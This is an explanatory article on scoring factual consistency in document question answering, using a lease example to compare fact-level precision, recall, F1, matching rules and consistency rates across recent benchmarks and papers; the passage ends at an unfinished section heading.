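# Measuring factual consistency in document question answering: hallucinated and omitted facts

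## Answers, gold evidence and the two ways an answer can fail

Document question answering means answering a question from one or more documents instead of from general knowledge. Someone supplies a document, such as a lease or an annual report, and asks a question in ordinary language. A language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) then writes a reply in its own words. The reply is useful only if it matches the document, because a tenant who asks about a lease wants the terms of that lease, even if they differ from the usual ones.

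*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 1,124 questions on 273 PDF documents that average 51 pages. The evidence is on a single page for 397 questions and on several pages for 649. The other 78 have no answer in the document, so a model should decline to give one. Other tests spread the evidence over a whole collection. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) includes questions that require a count or a sum across many documents. It separates errors on these questions from hallucinations, because a wrong total may come from an overlooked document or bad arithmetic. It also includes questions about entities that appear nowhere in the collection, for which any specific answer is invented.

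Grading an answer requires first establishing what the document supports. *Gold evidence* is the set of passages that people, or the procedure that built the test, have marked as containing what an answer needs. ("Gold" is the field's usual word for a reference that graders treat as correct.) For DocScope, 13 annotators marked the relevant pages by hand, drew boxes around the relevant regions and wrote down the facts they found there, about five per question on average and 64 at most. The annotation alone took 260 hours, and two senior reviewers from outside the team then reviewed all of it.

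In this field, a *fact* is a short statement that a reader can judge true or false on its own. "The tenant must give 90 days' notice" is one fact. "The tenant must give 90 days' notice by registered mail" contains two, because one part could be right and the other wrong. Researchers also call facts claims, atomic facts or statements, and *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) calls them "legal data points". A *gold fact* is a fact drawn from the gold evidence that a complete answer should contain.

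### A tenant who wants to leave early

Suppose a tenant asks how to end a lease early. The gold evidence is one clause: "The tenant may end the lease early only after month 12, with 90 days' notice sent by registered mail and a fee of two months' rent." It contains four gold facts: the tenant may end the lease early only after month 12, must give 90 days' notice, must send the notice by registered mail, and must pay a fee of two months' rent.

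The model answers: "The tenant may end the lease early only after month 12, with 90 days' notice and a fee of one month's rent. The landlord refunds the deposit within 14 days."

This reads well and half of it is right. Laid out fact by fact, it looks like this:

| Subject | Gold evidence | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days | consistent |
| Earliest time | only after month 12 | only after month 12 | consistent |
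| Fee | two months' rent | one month's rent | hallucinated (contradicted) |
| Deposit | nothing | refund within 14 days | hallucinated (unsupported) |
| Form of notice | registered mail | nothing | omitted |

A *consistent* fact is one that the answer states and the gold evidence supports. A *hallucinated* fact is one that the answer states and the gold evidence either contradicts or does not support. The wrong fee contradicts the lease. The clause does not cover the deposit, so the 14 days could be invented or could come from another part of the lease, and a grader who has only the gold evidence cannot tell which. An *omitted* fact is a gold fact that the answer does not convey. The answer also fails to convey the true fee, but the table counts this mistake once, as a contradiction.

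A tenant who relies on this answer will set aside half the money the lease demands, and may well send the notice by email.

The two failures need different checks. A grader can catch the wrong fee by checking each statement in the answer against the lease. That won't reveal the missing registered mail term, because the answer doesn't mention it. To find that omission, the grader has to start from the lease and check whether the answer includes each relevant term.

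Lawyers check for both false statements and omissions when they review each other's work. Enguehard and colleagues interviewed four lawyers. One described comparing an answer with the contract sentence by sentence, and another described checking that, if there are five exceptions, all five are present. The team then had lawyers label answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, had written about contracts, including leases. Of 2,144 points, the lawyers marked 901 as correct, 24 as incorrect, 362 as irrelevant and 857 as missing. The count of missing points is more subjective than the count of incorrect ones, since it depends on how much a lawyer thinks an answer should include. Even so, a reviewer who looked only for false statements would have found very little wrong with these answers.

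### What a single verdict or a word count hides

Comparing the whole answer with the whole reference and giving one verdict is simpler, but it loses information about how the answer failed. *Long-Context Long-Form Question Answering for Legal Domain* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge. The judge lists the claims that the question requires from the source, then grades the answer "incorrect" if a claim in it is wrong, "partial" if a necessary claim is missing and "complete" if all are there. The lease answer meets the conditions for both "incorrect" and "partial", but the judge returns only one label, so one of the two failures goes unrecorded. Neither label identifies the fee or the registered mail as the problem.

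Accuracy alone can hide serious failures. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five versions of a system that answers questions about residential tenancy in New South Wales. A response counted as accurate if its outcome matched a reference outcome. Two legal experts also checked each response for serious failures, including unsupported deadlines or amounts, dangerous omissions and use of the wrong jurisdiction's law. Two of the versions had the same accuracy, 83.7%, but serious failures in 11.7% and 8.0% of their responses. On 300 test questions, that is 35 responses against 24, a gap that could be partly luck. The comparison between the plainest version and the one with the most safeguards is much firmer. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.3% to 84.0%, while serious failures fell from 20.7% to 5.7%.

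Another shortcut is to count shared words. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on models that take both images and text, sets out the standard calculation. Clean up both texts, then count the words they share, with a repeated word counting only as often as it occurs in both. Then:

- word precision = shared words / words in the answer
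- word recall = shared words / words in the reference
- word F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With articles and punctuation removed, the gold clause from the lease has 23 words and the answer has 25, and they share 18. Word precision is 0.72, word recall is 0.78 and word F1 is 0.75. The answer would cost the tenant a month's rent, but its F1 looks respectable and doesn't show that the problem is with the fee.

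The problem is worse when the answer improves. Correcting the fee raises the score from 0.75 to 0.79, while leaving the fee wrong and adding "sent by registered mail" raises it to 0.85. The second repair raises the score more than twice as much only because it involves more words.

Paraphrase causes the largest errors in word-overlap scores. Suppose the reference for the fee alone is "The tenant must pay a fee of two months' rent". The false sentence "The tenant must pay a fee of one month's rent" shares seven of its eight words with the reference, not counting articles, and scores 0.88. The true sentence "Leaving early costs twice the monthly rent" shares only the word "rent" and scores 0.14. *ENGRAM* (2025), a paper on memory for chat assistants, gives a similar example in which changing a birth month from March to February leaves the overlap high.

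Researchers have used such scores to decide which answers are hallucinations. A common rule uses ROUGE-L, a measure similar to word F1 that counts the longest sequence of shared words in the same order (gaps allowed), and treats any answer scoring below 0.3 as hallucinated. This rule accepts the false fee and rejects the true one. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared the rule with the judgments of three human annotators on 200 question-answer pairs. The rule's agreement with the annotators was 0.142, compared with 0.723 for a language model acting as judge. The sample deliberately included many pairs on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap on ordinary data is probably smaller. But the study also found that answers longer than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below the threshold whether or not they were accurate, which is a serious defect in a measure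 meant for free-text answers.

Enguehard and colleagues found a similar pattern in contract data. On their own collection, ROUGE and a similar score called BLEU had correlations of only 0.09 to 0.14 with the lawyers' correctness scores, where 1 would be perfect. Their fact-by-fact method reached 0.26 on that collection and 0.70 on a smaller public set. The 0.26 is low, but more than 90% of the answers were fully correct, and with so little variation, a few changed scores can change the correlation a lot.

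### Precision, recall and F1 over facts

The remedy is to keep the arithmetic and change the unit from words to facts. A person or a model splits the texts into facts and decides which of them agree. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, then define the scores as follows:

- *Fact precision* is the share of the answer's facts that the evidence supports.
- *Fact recall* is the share of the gold facts that the answer conveys.
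- *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The lease answer states four facts, and the gold evidence supports two of them: the length of notice and the earliest time. Fact precision is therefore 2/4. The answer conveys the same two of the four gold facts, so fact recall is also 2/4. F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5.

The invented deposit lowers only precision, and the omission of registered mail lowers only recall. The wrong fee lowers both, because the answer states a false fee and so fails to convey the true one. A wrong value for something the tenant asked about is therefore penalized more than an irrelevant invention, even though no one assigned weights to the errors.

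F1 combines precision and recall because either is easy to raise alone. An answer of only "90 days' notice" would have a precision of 1/1 and a recall of 1/4. The ordinary average of those is 0.63, higher than the original answer's 0.5, even though this one leaves out three of the four facts the tenant needs. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower score and gives 0.4. An answer with all four gold facts and four unsupported extras would have a recall of 4/4, a precision of 4/8 and an F1 of 0.67. Whether that answer is better than the original depends on what the extras are, which F1 does not measure. F1 also treats contradicted and unsupported facts alike, which is why Jafari and colleagues report contradictions separately.

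These metrics are not always defined the same way. Enguehard and colleagues define "precision" as the number of correct points divided by the number of correct and irrelevant points, and count false statements in a separate score called correctness. If their graders marked both the fee and the deposit as incorrect, the lease answer would still have a perfect "precision" of 2/2. Anyone comparing figures from two papers should first check the denominators.

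Researchers disagree about whether a consistency score should count omissions. *TRUE* (2022), a survey of consistency measures, calls a text consistent if all the factual information it conveys agrees with its source. By that definition, leaving out registered mail would not lower the lease answer's score. Feng and colleagues, however, label both hallucinated and unmentioned facts "not consistent". The choice can change which system looks best. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on questions about photographs. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the reference facts least often, in 2.6% of checks against 4.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini left out far less and came first on the score that counted both contradictions and omissions, by 58.7 to 53.1.

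## How an answer is split into facts, matched and scored

Fact precision, fact recall and F1 are simple fractions, and most of the work is getting the counts. An *extractor*, either a person or a model, splits the answer and the gold evidence into facts. A *matcher*, also a person or a model, decides which facts agree, or whether a text supports a fact. The matcher's decisions are then converted into a score. Each step has several reasonable versions, and the same answer can get very different scores depending on which versions a team picks.

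### Splitting the texts into facts

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) list four operations for extracting facts in *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, which compares Wikipedia biographies in different languages fact by fact. Decomposition splits a sentence that makes several claims, so a sentence about Marie Curie's two Nobel Prizes becomes two facts. Decontextualization rewrites a fact so that it makes sense on its own, for instance by replacing "she" with Curie's name. Selection drops statements that nobody could check, such as a prediction that solar power could transform humanity's future. Disambiguation deals with sentences that have two readings. In "John met Paul after he won the award", either man could be the winner, and if the context doesn't show which, the extractor should leave the fact out.

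In question answering, the missing context is often in the question. If a tenant asks how much notice an early exit requires and the model replies "90 days", the reply is not a complete statement. *JointCQ* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, therefore treats the question as part of the context. The extractor can then produce "The tenant must give 90 days' notice to end the lease early", which a matcher can check.

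A fact needs to keep any context that could change the verdict if left out. For example, "The notice period is 90 days" might be true of ending a lease early but false of an ordinary end to the lease, so the fact has to include the words "to end the lease early". *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), which introduces an extractor called Claimify, uses this as one of three tests of a good extractor. The other two are that the source text supports every extracted fact and that the extractor misses nothing checkable.

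The order of splitting and adding context also matters. Song and colleagues found that an extractor that splits first and adds context afterwards can copy the same context into several facts. From the lease clause, it might produce "The tenant must give 90 days' notice after month 12" and "The tenant must send the 90 days' notice by registered mail". Both facts include the notice period, so if the model had written 30 days, that one error would count as two false facts.

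Plain repetition causes a similar problem. Suppose the lease answer gave the notice period three times in different words. Without deduplication, it would have six facts, four of them supported, and its precision would rise from 2/4 to 4/6 even though the repetition added no information. *DailyReport* (2026), a test of AI systems that search for information, gives usable rules for removing duplicates. Two statements of the same fact in different words are duplicates. If one statement contains another, the extractor keeps the shorter one unless it has lost key information. Statements about the same subject with different details are separate facts. Under these rules, the extractor would drop "the tenant must give notice", keep "the tenant must give 90 days' notice", and count the registered mail requirement as a separate fact.

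The extractor also has to decide which facts are relevant to the question. The gold evidence may be a whole page that includes a rule about pets, and an answer about ending the lease shouldn't lose marks for omitting that rule. Tamhane, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Agentic Evaluation for Real-Time Data Science Tasks*, filter only the gold facts. They keep every fact in the answer, because including irrelevant facts is a fault worth recording. In the lease example, filtering the answer's facts too could remove the invented deposit refund, which would raise precision from 2/4 to 2/3.

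In practice, extraction is often rougher than this. In *WildGraphBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) take their gold facts from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. A language model removes the footnote markers from each sentence and fixes unclear references, and the team drops any sentence whose cited pages it could not collect. For questions that call for a summary, they gather all the statements in one section of an article and remove duplicates. But each sentence becomes one statement, so a sentence with three dates can remain a single "fact" even though an answer could get any of the dates wrong.

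Different extractors also split the same text into different numbers of facts. *VeriFact* (2025) reports an average of 24.2 facts per response for FactScore, an earlier method, and 32.3 for its own. If both extractors found the same two false facts in an average response, the share of false facts would be 8.3% with FactScore and 6.2% with VeriFact. Scores from two papers are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same extractor. A gap of a point or two may come only from how finely each extractor splits sentences.

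### Why matching has a direction

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is true. Entailment may hold in one direction but not the other. If the lease requires 90 days' notice, then it requires over 60. But requiring over 60 days doesn't entail requiring 90, since the figure could be 75.

For precision, the matcher checks whether each answer fact follows from the evidence, and for recall, it checks whether each gold fact follows from the answer. An answer of "over 60 days" passes the precision check but fails the recall check. That seems right, because the answer is true but a tenant who relied on it and gave 61 days' notice would break the lease.

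The table below compares several possible answers with a single gold fact, "The tenant must give 90 days' notice".

| Statement in the answer | Follows from the gold fact | Entails the gold fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice period is 90 days | yes | yes | supported, and conveys the gold fact |
| The notice period is over 60 days | yes | no | supported, but the gold fact is missing |
| The tenant must give 90 days' notice by registered mail | no | yes | conveys the gold fact, but needs more evidence for support |
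| The notice period is 30 days | no, contradicts it | no, contradicts it | hallucinated (contradicted) |
| The landlord refunds the deposit within 14 days | no | no | hallucinated (unsupported), unless other evidence supports it |

The registered mail row shows why a precision check should use all the gold evidence. The notice period alone doesn't support the whole statement, but the full clause does.

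Some matchers can't produce all of these results. Song and colleagues tried MiniCheck-7B, a model that labels a statement only "supported" or "unsupported". Running it in both directions can identify equivalent statements and pairs where one contains more information than the other. It cannot separate the 30 days from the deposit refund, because it labels both "unsupported". A model with three labels (entailed, neutral and contradicted) can separate them, although *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026) reports that the checker it tested was clearly weak on contradictions.

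Another approach takes less computation because it measures similarity instead of entailment. A program turns each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the cosine similarity of two lists, which is close to 1 when the statements use related language. *PaperTrail* (2026), which covers questions about research papers, counts two claims as matched when their similarity exceeds 0.9. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot show that "90 days" entails "over 60 days" but not the reverse.

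It also handles contradictions badly, because contradictory statements can be very similar, such as "a fee of one month's rent" and "a fee of two months' rent". In the data of Song and colleagues, the average similarity was 0.885 for pairs that contradicted each other. For pairs that agreed fully or in part, the averages ranged from 0.843 to 0.960, depending on the type of agreement. A threshold low enough to accept a typical pair of the lowest-scoring type would also accept a typical contradiction.

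Similarity can still reduce the number of judgments needed. The English biographies in that study have about 31 facts on average and the other versions about 89, so comparing every fact with every other would take about 2,750 judgments for a typical pair. Song and colleagues keep only the five most similar candidates for each fact, drop any with a similarity of 0.7 or less, and have a language model judge the rest. *LongRecall* (2025) computes recall in the same two stages. Either stage can miss a fact that the answer conveys, because the first may not select the right candidate and the second may wrongly reject it. Only the second stage can produce a false match, because it decides whether each candidate matches.

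Even a careful entailment check needs a rule about conditions. *FactReview* (2026), a system for checking claims in scientific papers, does not match a result with a broader claim if the missing conditions could change whether the claim is true. Under that rule, "the tenant may end the lease early" does not match "the tenant may end the lease early only after month 12", because only the first would let a tenant end the lease in month 5.

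### Comparing with a list of facts or with the full text

A matcher can compare each gold fact with the list of facts extracted from the answer, or with the answer's full text. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGCHECKER*, took the second route in an earlier scheme for systems that retrieve passages and then answer from them. They extract claims from the answer and from a reference answer, and check each set against the other side's full text:

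- precision = answer claims that the reference answer entails / all answer claims
- recall = reference claims that the answer entails / all reference claims

Using the answer's full text makes recall less sensitive to how the extractor split the answer. Suppose the gold fact is "The tenant must give 90 days' notice by registered mail", and the extractor has split the answer into "The tenant must give 90 days' notice" and "The tenant must send the notice by registered mail". Neither answer fact entails the gold fact alone, so a matcher that checks the answer facts one at a time will report an omission, although the answer contains everything in the gold fact. A matcher that uses the full text should find that the answer entails the gold fact.

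In PaperTrail, too, the reference claims are coarser than the extracted ones. Its matcher works from lists of claims, and PaperTrail warns that the measured precision will be too low because a valid small claim may have no counterpart in the reference set.

One advantage of lists is that developers can inspect them. Tamhane and colleagues record every unmatched answer fact and unmatched gold fact word for word, so anyone who doubts a score can see what caused it. Full-text checking also produces a verdict on each claim, but it doesn't identify which answer fact corresponds to which gold fact, and some scoring rules need those pairs.

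Ru and colleagues also compare the answer's claims with the retrieved passages to find where errors come from. In their best-scoring setup, built on a 2024 version of GPT-4, 62.0% of the answer's claims agreed with the reference answer. Of the remaining 38%, 28.9 points had support in retrieved passages that also contained something relevant, and 3.5 had support in irrelevant ones. The other 5.7 points had no support in any passage, and they call only these claims hallucinations. Using one minus precision as the hallucination rate would give a figure more than six times as high.

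The scheme's scores agreed fairly well with human preferences. On 280 pairs of answers, their correlation with the annotators' overall preferences was 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the best rival measure and 0.70 between two annotators. However, the annotators saw GPT-4 critiques comparing each answer with the reference, which may have led them to give more weight to what a claim checker measures.

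### Best match and one-to-one matching

Once the matcher has two lists, it needs a rule for what happens when one fact agrees with several. Wang and colleagues use the *best match*. Let Match(g, a) be 1 if answer fact a correctly paraphrases gold fact g, and 0 otherwise. Then:

- recall = the sum, over all gold facts g, of the highest Match(g, a) for any answer fact a, divided by the number of gold facts
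- precision = the sum, over all answer facts a, of the highest Match(g, a) for any gold fact g, divided by the number of answer facts

Match is always 0 or 1, so a fact's highest Match value is 1 if it has at least one partner. Under this rule, a single answer fact can be the partner of any number of gold facts.

*One-to-one matching* forbids that. Each fact can belong to at most one pair. If M is the number of pairs, then:

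- precision = M / number of answer facts
- recall = M / number of gold facts

Tamhane and colleagues use this rule with no partial credit. In a real case they describe, a user at a financial company wanted a model to flag credit card accounts at risk of default. An AI agent had to find the right datasets, choose the input variables and define what counts as a default. Its response contained about 14 facts, the gold list had about 12, and about 5 matched: the type of prediction, three input variables and a yes-or-no target. Precision was therefore 5/14, or 36%, and recall was 5/12, or 42%.

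The response has about nine unmatched facts, including the wrong datasets, a definition of default based on how much of their credit people use, and extra variables such as the interest rate. About seven gold facts are also unmatched, including the right datasets, the failed payment that should have defined a default, and a warning to exclude one variable that would reveal the outcome. The agent picked financial datasets but not the required bundle, and the scoring gives no partial credit.

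In one-to-one matching, the choice of pairs can affect the score. Suppose an answer yields two facts: "The tenant must give 90 days' notice by registered mail", which the extractor failed to split, and "The tenant must use registered mail". The first fact could pair with either the notice period or the registered mail requirement, but the second could pair only with the registered mail requirement. If the matcher pairs the first fact with registered mail, the second is left unmatched and the notice period appears to be omitted. Pairing the first fact with the notice period allows both to be matched.

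FactReview avoids this mistake by choosing the assignment with the most pairs, and breaks ties by similarity. *ActReview* (2026), a paper on generating peer reviews, instead maximizes the total similarity of all pairs. The results can differ because one very close pair may add more similarity than two mediocre ones. Maximizing the number of pairs seems better for counting facts, provided the matcher has already rejected pairs whose facts don't agree.

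Song and colleagues use a third rule, which divides the credit. If an answer fact matches four gold facts, it earns a quarter of a point towards precision. If four answer facts match the same gold fact, that gold fact earns a quarter of a point towards recall.

To compare the rules, suppose the model answers the tenant by copying the lease clause word for word, and the extractor leaves the sentence whole. The answer is perfect, and it has one fact against four gold facts. If the matcher accepts a sentence that conveys a gold fact along with other things, the scores are:

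| Rule | Fact precision | Fact recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match | 1/1 | 4/4 | 1.00 |
| One-to-one | 1/1 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| Divided credit | 1/4 | 4/4 | 0.40 |

One-to-one matching wrongly counts three omissions. Divided credit gives low precision to an answer with nothing false in it. Best match scores this case correctly, but only because the matcher was lenient. If it required a strict paraphrase of each gold fact, the long sentence would match none of them and every score would be zero. If the extractor splits the sentence into its four facts, all three rules give 1.00.

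The rules also score repetition differently. An answer that gives only the notice period, in three different wordings that survive deduplication, has a best-match precision of 3/3 and recall of 1/4. One-to-one matching lowers precision to 1/3, which at least penalizes the repetition. Divided credit leaves precision at 3/3 but cuts recall to 1/12, even though repeating a fact doesn't make the answer less complete. Song and colleagues designed divided credit to grade extractors, for which a duplicate is a real error, and it is poorly suited to grading answers.

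One-to-one matching is fair when the same extractor has split both texts into facts of similar size. If the gold facts are whole Wikipedia sentences and the answer facts are smaller, or the reverse, it will count some facts as hallucinated or omitted only because the texts were split differently.

### From labels to a consistency rate

Suppose the matching is one-to-one. Let C be the number of consistent facts, H the number of hallucinated facts and O the number of omitted facts. The answer then has C + H facts and the gold list has C + O. The *consistency rate* is the share of all these facts that are consistent:

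consistency rate = C / (C + H + O)

It is closely related to F1. Write P for precision, R for recall and F for F1:

- P = C / (C + H)
- R = C / (C + O)
- F = 2PR / (P + R) = 2C / (2C + H + O)

Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossModalQA*, a test of questions that need both text and images, define F1 directly in the last of these forms. It counts each consistent fact twice, once for its place in the answer and once for its place in the gold list. The consistency rate counts it once. To convert one score into the other, subtract F from 2:

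2 − F = 2(C + H + O) / (2C + H + O)

Dividing F by this cancels the common denominator and the factor of 2:

F / (2 − F) = C / (C + H + O)

The consistency rate contains the same information as F1 but on a harsher scale. An F1 of 0.9 becomes 0.82, 0.8 becomes 0.67 and 0.5 becomes 0.33. The two scores are equal only at 0 and 1. They rank any two individual answers the same way, but their averages over many questions can produce different rankings.

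Tamhane and colleagues call this rate "accuracy". They divide the number of matched facts by the number of distinct facts on the two lists, which in the credit card case gives 5 / (14 + 12 − 5) = 5/21, or 24%. The F1 for that case is 10/26, or 0.385, and 0.385 / (2 − 0.385) gives the same 24%. Although 5 of the response's 14 facts matched, or 36%, someone who saw "24% accuracy" might assume that three quarters of the response was wrong.

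The formula needs a single value for C, and best-match or full-text checking may not supply one. If an answer consists of the earlier copied lease clause, still unsplit, plus the invented deposit refund, it has one supported fact and one hallucinated fact. Counting the supported facts in the answer gives a rate of 1/2. Counting the gold facts it conveys gives four, with one hallucination, so the rate is 4/5. A team reporting a consistency rate under these rules has to specify which count it used, or compute the rate from F1, which gives 1/2 here.

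### Counting a wrong value once or twice

The wrong fee in the original lease answer is awkward to score because this one mistake is both a false statement and a missing gold fact.

Counting it once, as a hallucination, gives C = 2, H = 2 (the fee and the deposit refund) and O = 1 (registered mail). The consistency rate is 2/5, or 40%. Counting it as both a hallucination and an omission raises O to 2 and lowers the rate to 2/6, or 33%.

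Only the second figure agrees with the formula for F1, because the lease answer had an F1 of 0.5 and 0.5 / 1.5 is 1/3. Counting the fee once gives a figure that doesn't match the formula, because C + O is then three, although the gold list has four facts.

Counting a wrong number once reflects the fact that the model made one mistake. Counting it twice, as both a hallucination and an omission, may lead a developer who reads the totals to look for an omission that is really the same error. But counting once gives a false fee the same error rate as a missing one. If the model had not mentioned the fee at all, then C = 2, H = 1 (the deposit) and O = 2 (registered mail and the fee), and the rate would still be 2/5.

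That seems wrong for the tenant, who may still check the lease if the answer doesn't mention a fee, but has a reason to stop looking if it says "one month's rent". Double counting at least ranks the two answers correctly, scoring the one with the false fee at 33% and the one that omits the fee at 40%. The size of that gap is a side effect of the formula, so a team that cares about the difference would do better to choose the penalty for contradictions deliberately.

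Double counting also happens automatically when a matcher only sorts facts into matched and unmatched, because it leaves the false fee unmatched on one list and the true fee unmatched on the other. In the credit card case, the datasets and the definition of default each appear among both the response's errors and its omissions. If each is one fact on each list, counting them once would reduce the denominator from 21 to 19 and raise the rate from 24% to 26%. To count them once, the matcher needs a contradiction label for pairs of facts that give conflicting values for the same thing.

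### One verdict for the whole answer

Some tests use an all-or-nothing score instead of fractions. Cai and colleagues report one alongside F1. An answer scores 1 if it has no unsupported or omitted facts, and 0 otherwise.

Feng and colleagues use a similar verdict for final answers in DocScope. A language model compares the answer with the gold answer and labels it consistent or inconsistent. One missing required item makes the whole answer inconsistent, and so does one added falsehood, even if the correct answer is also there. Either the fee or the registered mail would be enough to fail the lease answer. The deposit refund might pass if it were the only fault, because the rules allow extra details that do not contradict the gold answer, and the model is not given the document to check them.

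This strictness suits DocScope, where the gold answers average about five tokens. An answer to a question such as which year a factory opened can rarely be half right. The verdict is harsher on longer answers. If a model gets each of ten required facts right 90% of the time, independently, it will produce a perfect list about 35% of the time. A model that gets each fact right 80% of the time will do so about 11% of the time. The verdict widens the gap between the two models, but it can't show how many errors a failed answer had.

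A graded verdict allows partial credit but does not separate omissions from irrelevant additions. In *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test on essays by five Chinese writers, a model grades each answer from 0 to 3. It lowers the grade for either failure, so an answer that omits a gold claim and a complete answer that adds irrelevant content can both receive a 2.

DocScope also has a fact-level score, which Feng and colleagues call the consistency rate, that differs from C / (C + H + O). Their formula divides the consistent facts by all the facts that the model extracted, which would make it a kind of precision. But under its instructions, the judge receives a list of the gold facts on a page and decides whether the model's response supports each one, which is recall. On that reading, the lease answer scores 2/4, and the invented deposit refund doesn't affect the score because it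 is not on the gold list.

The judge also accepts a fact only if a citation to the right page comes directly after it in a fixed format. A correct statement followed by "on page 14" in plain text counts as not consistent. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score on this measure, 77.4%, compared with 68.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini had slightly more correct final answers, 78.9% to 76.0%. Gemini's lower fact score could be partly due to how it writes citations.

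## The case for scoring only what the answer states

Fact precision, C / (C + H), is the consistency rate with omissions removed. It does not penalize the lease answer for leaving out the registered mail term. There are good reasons to score answers this way, even though ignoring the missing term looks like an obvious defect.

### False statements, gaps and short answers

A tenant who is given a false fee has a reason to stop looking. If the answer instead states that the model couldn't find the fee, the tenant needs only a few minutes to open the lease or call the landlord.

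*Measuring Correct Work* (Shrout and Roig, 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do office work. When an agent reports that it couldn't find something, a person follows up, which causes a delay. An invented value appears in the expected place and format, so it passes straight into the next step. To catch it, someone has to go back to the source documents, which is the work the company deployed the agent to avoid. One invented value can therefore cancel the savings from many correct ones.

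The argument works well for the fee but less well for the registered mail requirement. The lease answer leaves out the form of notice without saying so, and the tenant sees no gap. Shrout and Roig describe a gap that the model declares, but a silent one can be just as hard to notice as an invented fact. The two errors still differ in that the false fee gives the tenant a wrong belief, while the omission leaves them as ignorant as before.

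A short answer may also be all the user wanted. If the tenant asks only how much notice the lease requires, "90 days" is a full reply, but a grader who treats all four facts in the clause as gold facts would give it a recall of 1/4. Filtering the gold facts by the question would fix this, but the score would then depend on how the grader reads the question, while precision is 1/1 on any reading. This defense doesn't apply to the tenant's original question, because the notice period alone isn't enough to end a lease early.

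### Checking what is there and choosing what should be

A grader can measure precision with only the answer and the lease. To measure recall, someone first has to decide what a complete answer contains, and the lease doesn't specify that. For example, an annotator might think an answer about leaving early should mention cleaning the flat before handover, and add that as a fifth gold fact. The lease answer's recall would then fall from 2/4 to 2/5 even though the answer hadn't changed, while its precision would stay at 2/4.

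Santillana (2026), who criticises precision-only scoring in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, concedes that tests on open-ended subjects have no complete list of relevant facts. To measure recall exactly, Santillana chose Formula 1 racing, where a program can use timing data to list the facts that an explanation of a team's tyre strategy should cover, such as the laps on which the driver stopped, the tyre changes and the finishing position. An ordinary lease comes with no such list, and how people draw one up is a separate problem.

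Measuring precision involves a smaller version of the same difficulty. To call the 14-day deposit refund unsupported, a reader has to know that nothing else in the lease supports it. A careful reader can check one lease in an hour, but checking a collection of several hundred documents is much harder.

### One score for two failures

A combined score can also hide which failure occurred. Suppose one model tells the tenant only that early exit is possible after month 12 with 90 days' notice, while another gives all four terms and adds four invented ones. The consistency rate is 2/4 for the first answer and 4/8 for the second, and F1 is 0.67 for both. A developer who saw only the combined score wouldn't know whether the model was omitting facts or inventing them. Precision distinguishes the two answers because it is 2/2 for the first and 4/8 for the second.

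This is a strong argument against merging the two failures but a weak one for ignoring omissions, because publishing precision and recall side by side would separate the answers just as well. Shrout and Roig do something similar. They publish a model's rate of invented answers and its accuracy at finding facts as separate figures, partly because a model that answers almost nothing looks good on the first figure alone. They also vary the weights by job, and give more weight to avoiding inventions for an agent that answers customers' questions about company policy without human checking than for any other role.

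### TRUE and FActScore

Two papers from 2022 and 2023 turned this view into a definition and a score. *TRUE* defined a text as consistent if everything it conveys agrees with its source, and applied this definition to 11 existing datasets, including news summaries and chatbot replies. The text doesn't have to be true in the wider world. If a local law capped notice periods at 60 days, an answer of "90 days" would still be consistent with the lease. *TRUE* also notes that a text conveying only part of its source may be consistent with it, even though it isn't a paraphrase.

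*TRUE* gave each text a single label, and a text failed if it made any claim that the source contradicted or didn't support. The lease answer fails, but it would pass if the model deleted the fee and the deposit refund, even though two of the four terms would still be missing.

It made sense at the time to check for unsupported claims before checking for omissions. The share of consistent texts varied a lot between datasets, but in one collection of news summaries it was only 10.2%, meaning about nine in ten summaries contained something the article didn't support. *TRUE* defended its all-or-nothing label on similar grounds, arguing that models were too early in their development for finer labels to be worth the trouble.

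A year later, *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single label with fact precision, measured against a source the grader chooses. A model's FActScore is its average fact precision over the prompts it answers. The score rests on the assumptions that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The lease clause meets the first and third assumptions but not the second, because an error of one month's rent matters more to most tenants than a wrong refund date.

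Min and colleagues had three systems write biographies of 183 people, and paid annotators to check every fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, so the more lasting result is the agreement between annotators. When two of them labeled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. That supports the claim that people can check stated facts reliably, although Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because they contain few debatable statements.

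Even this score depends on a judgment about relevance. Annotators marked some facts as irrelevant to the person, and the published figures count those facts as failures. PerplexityAI often copied irrelevant search results into its biographies. Excluding irrelevant facts would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that the score excludes prompts a model declines to answer, which were 14.2% of prompts for ChatGPT, and does not penalize omissions. For example, they show a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate throughout but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommended reporting the share of declined prompts and the average number of facts alongside the score. The number of facts matters because GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores in a later test, although GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT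 gave 37.

### Testing for inventions with generated documents

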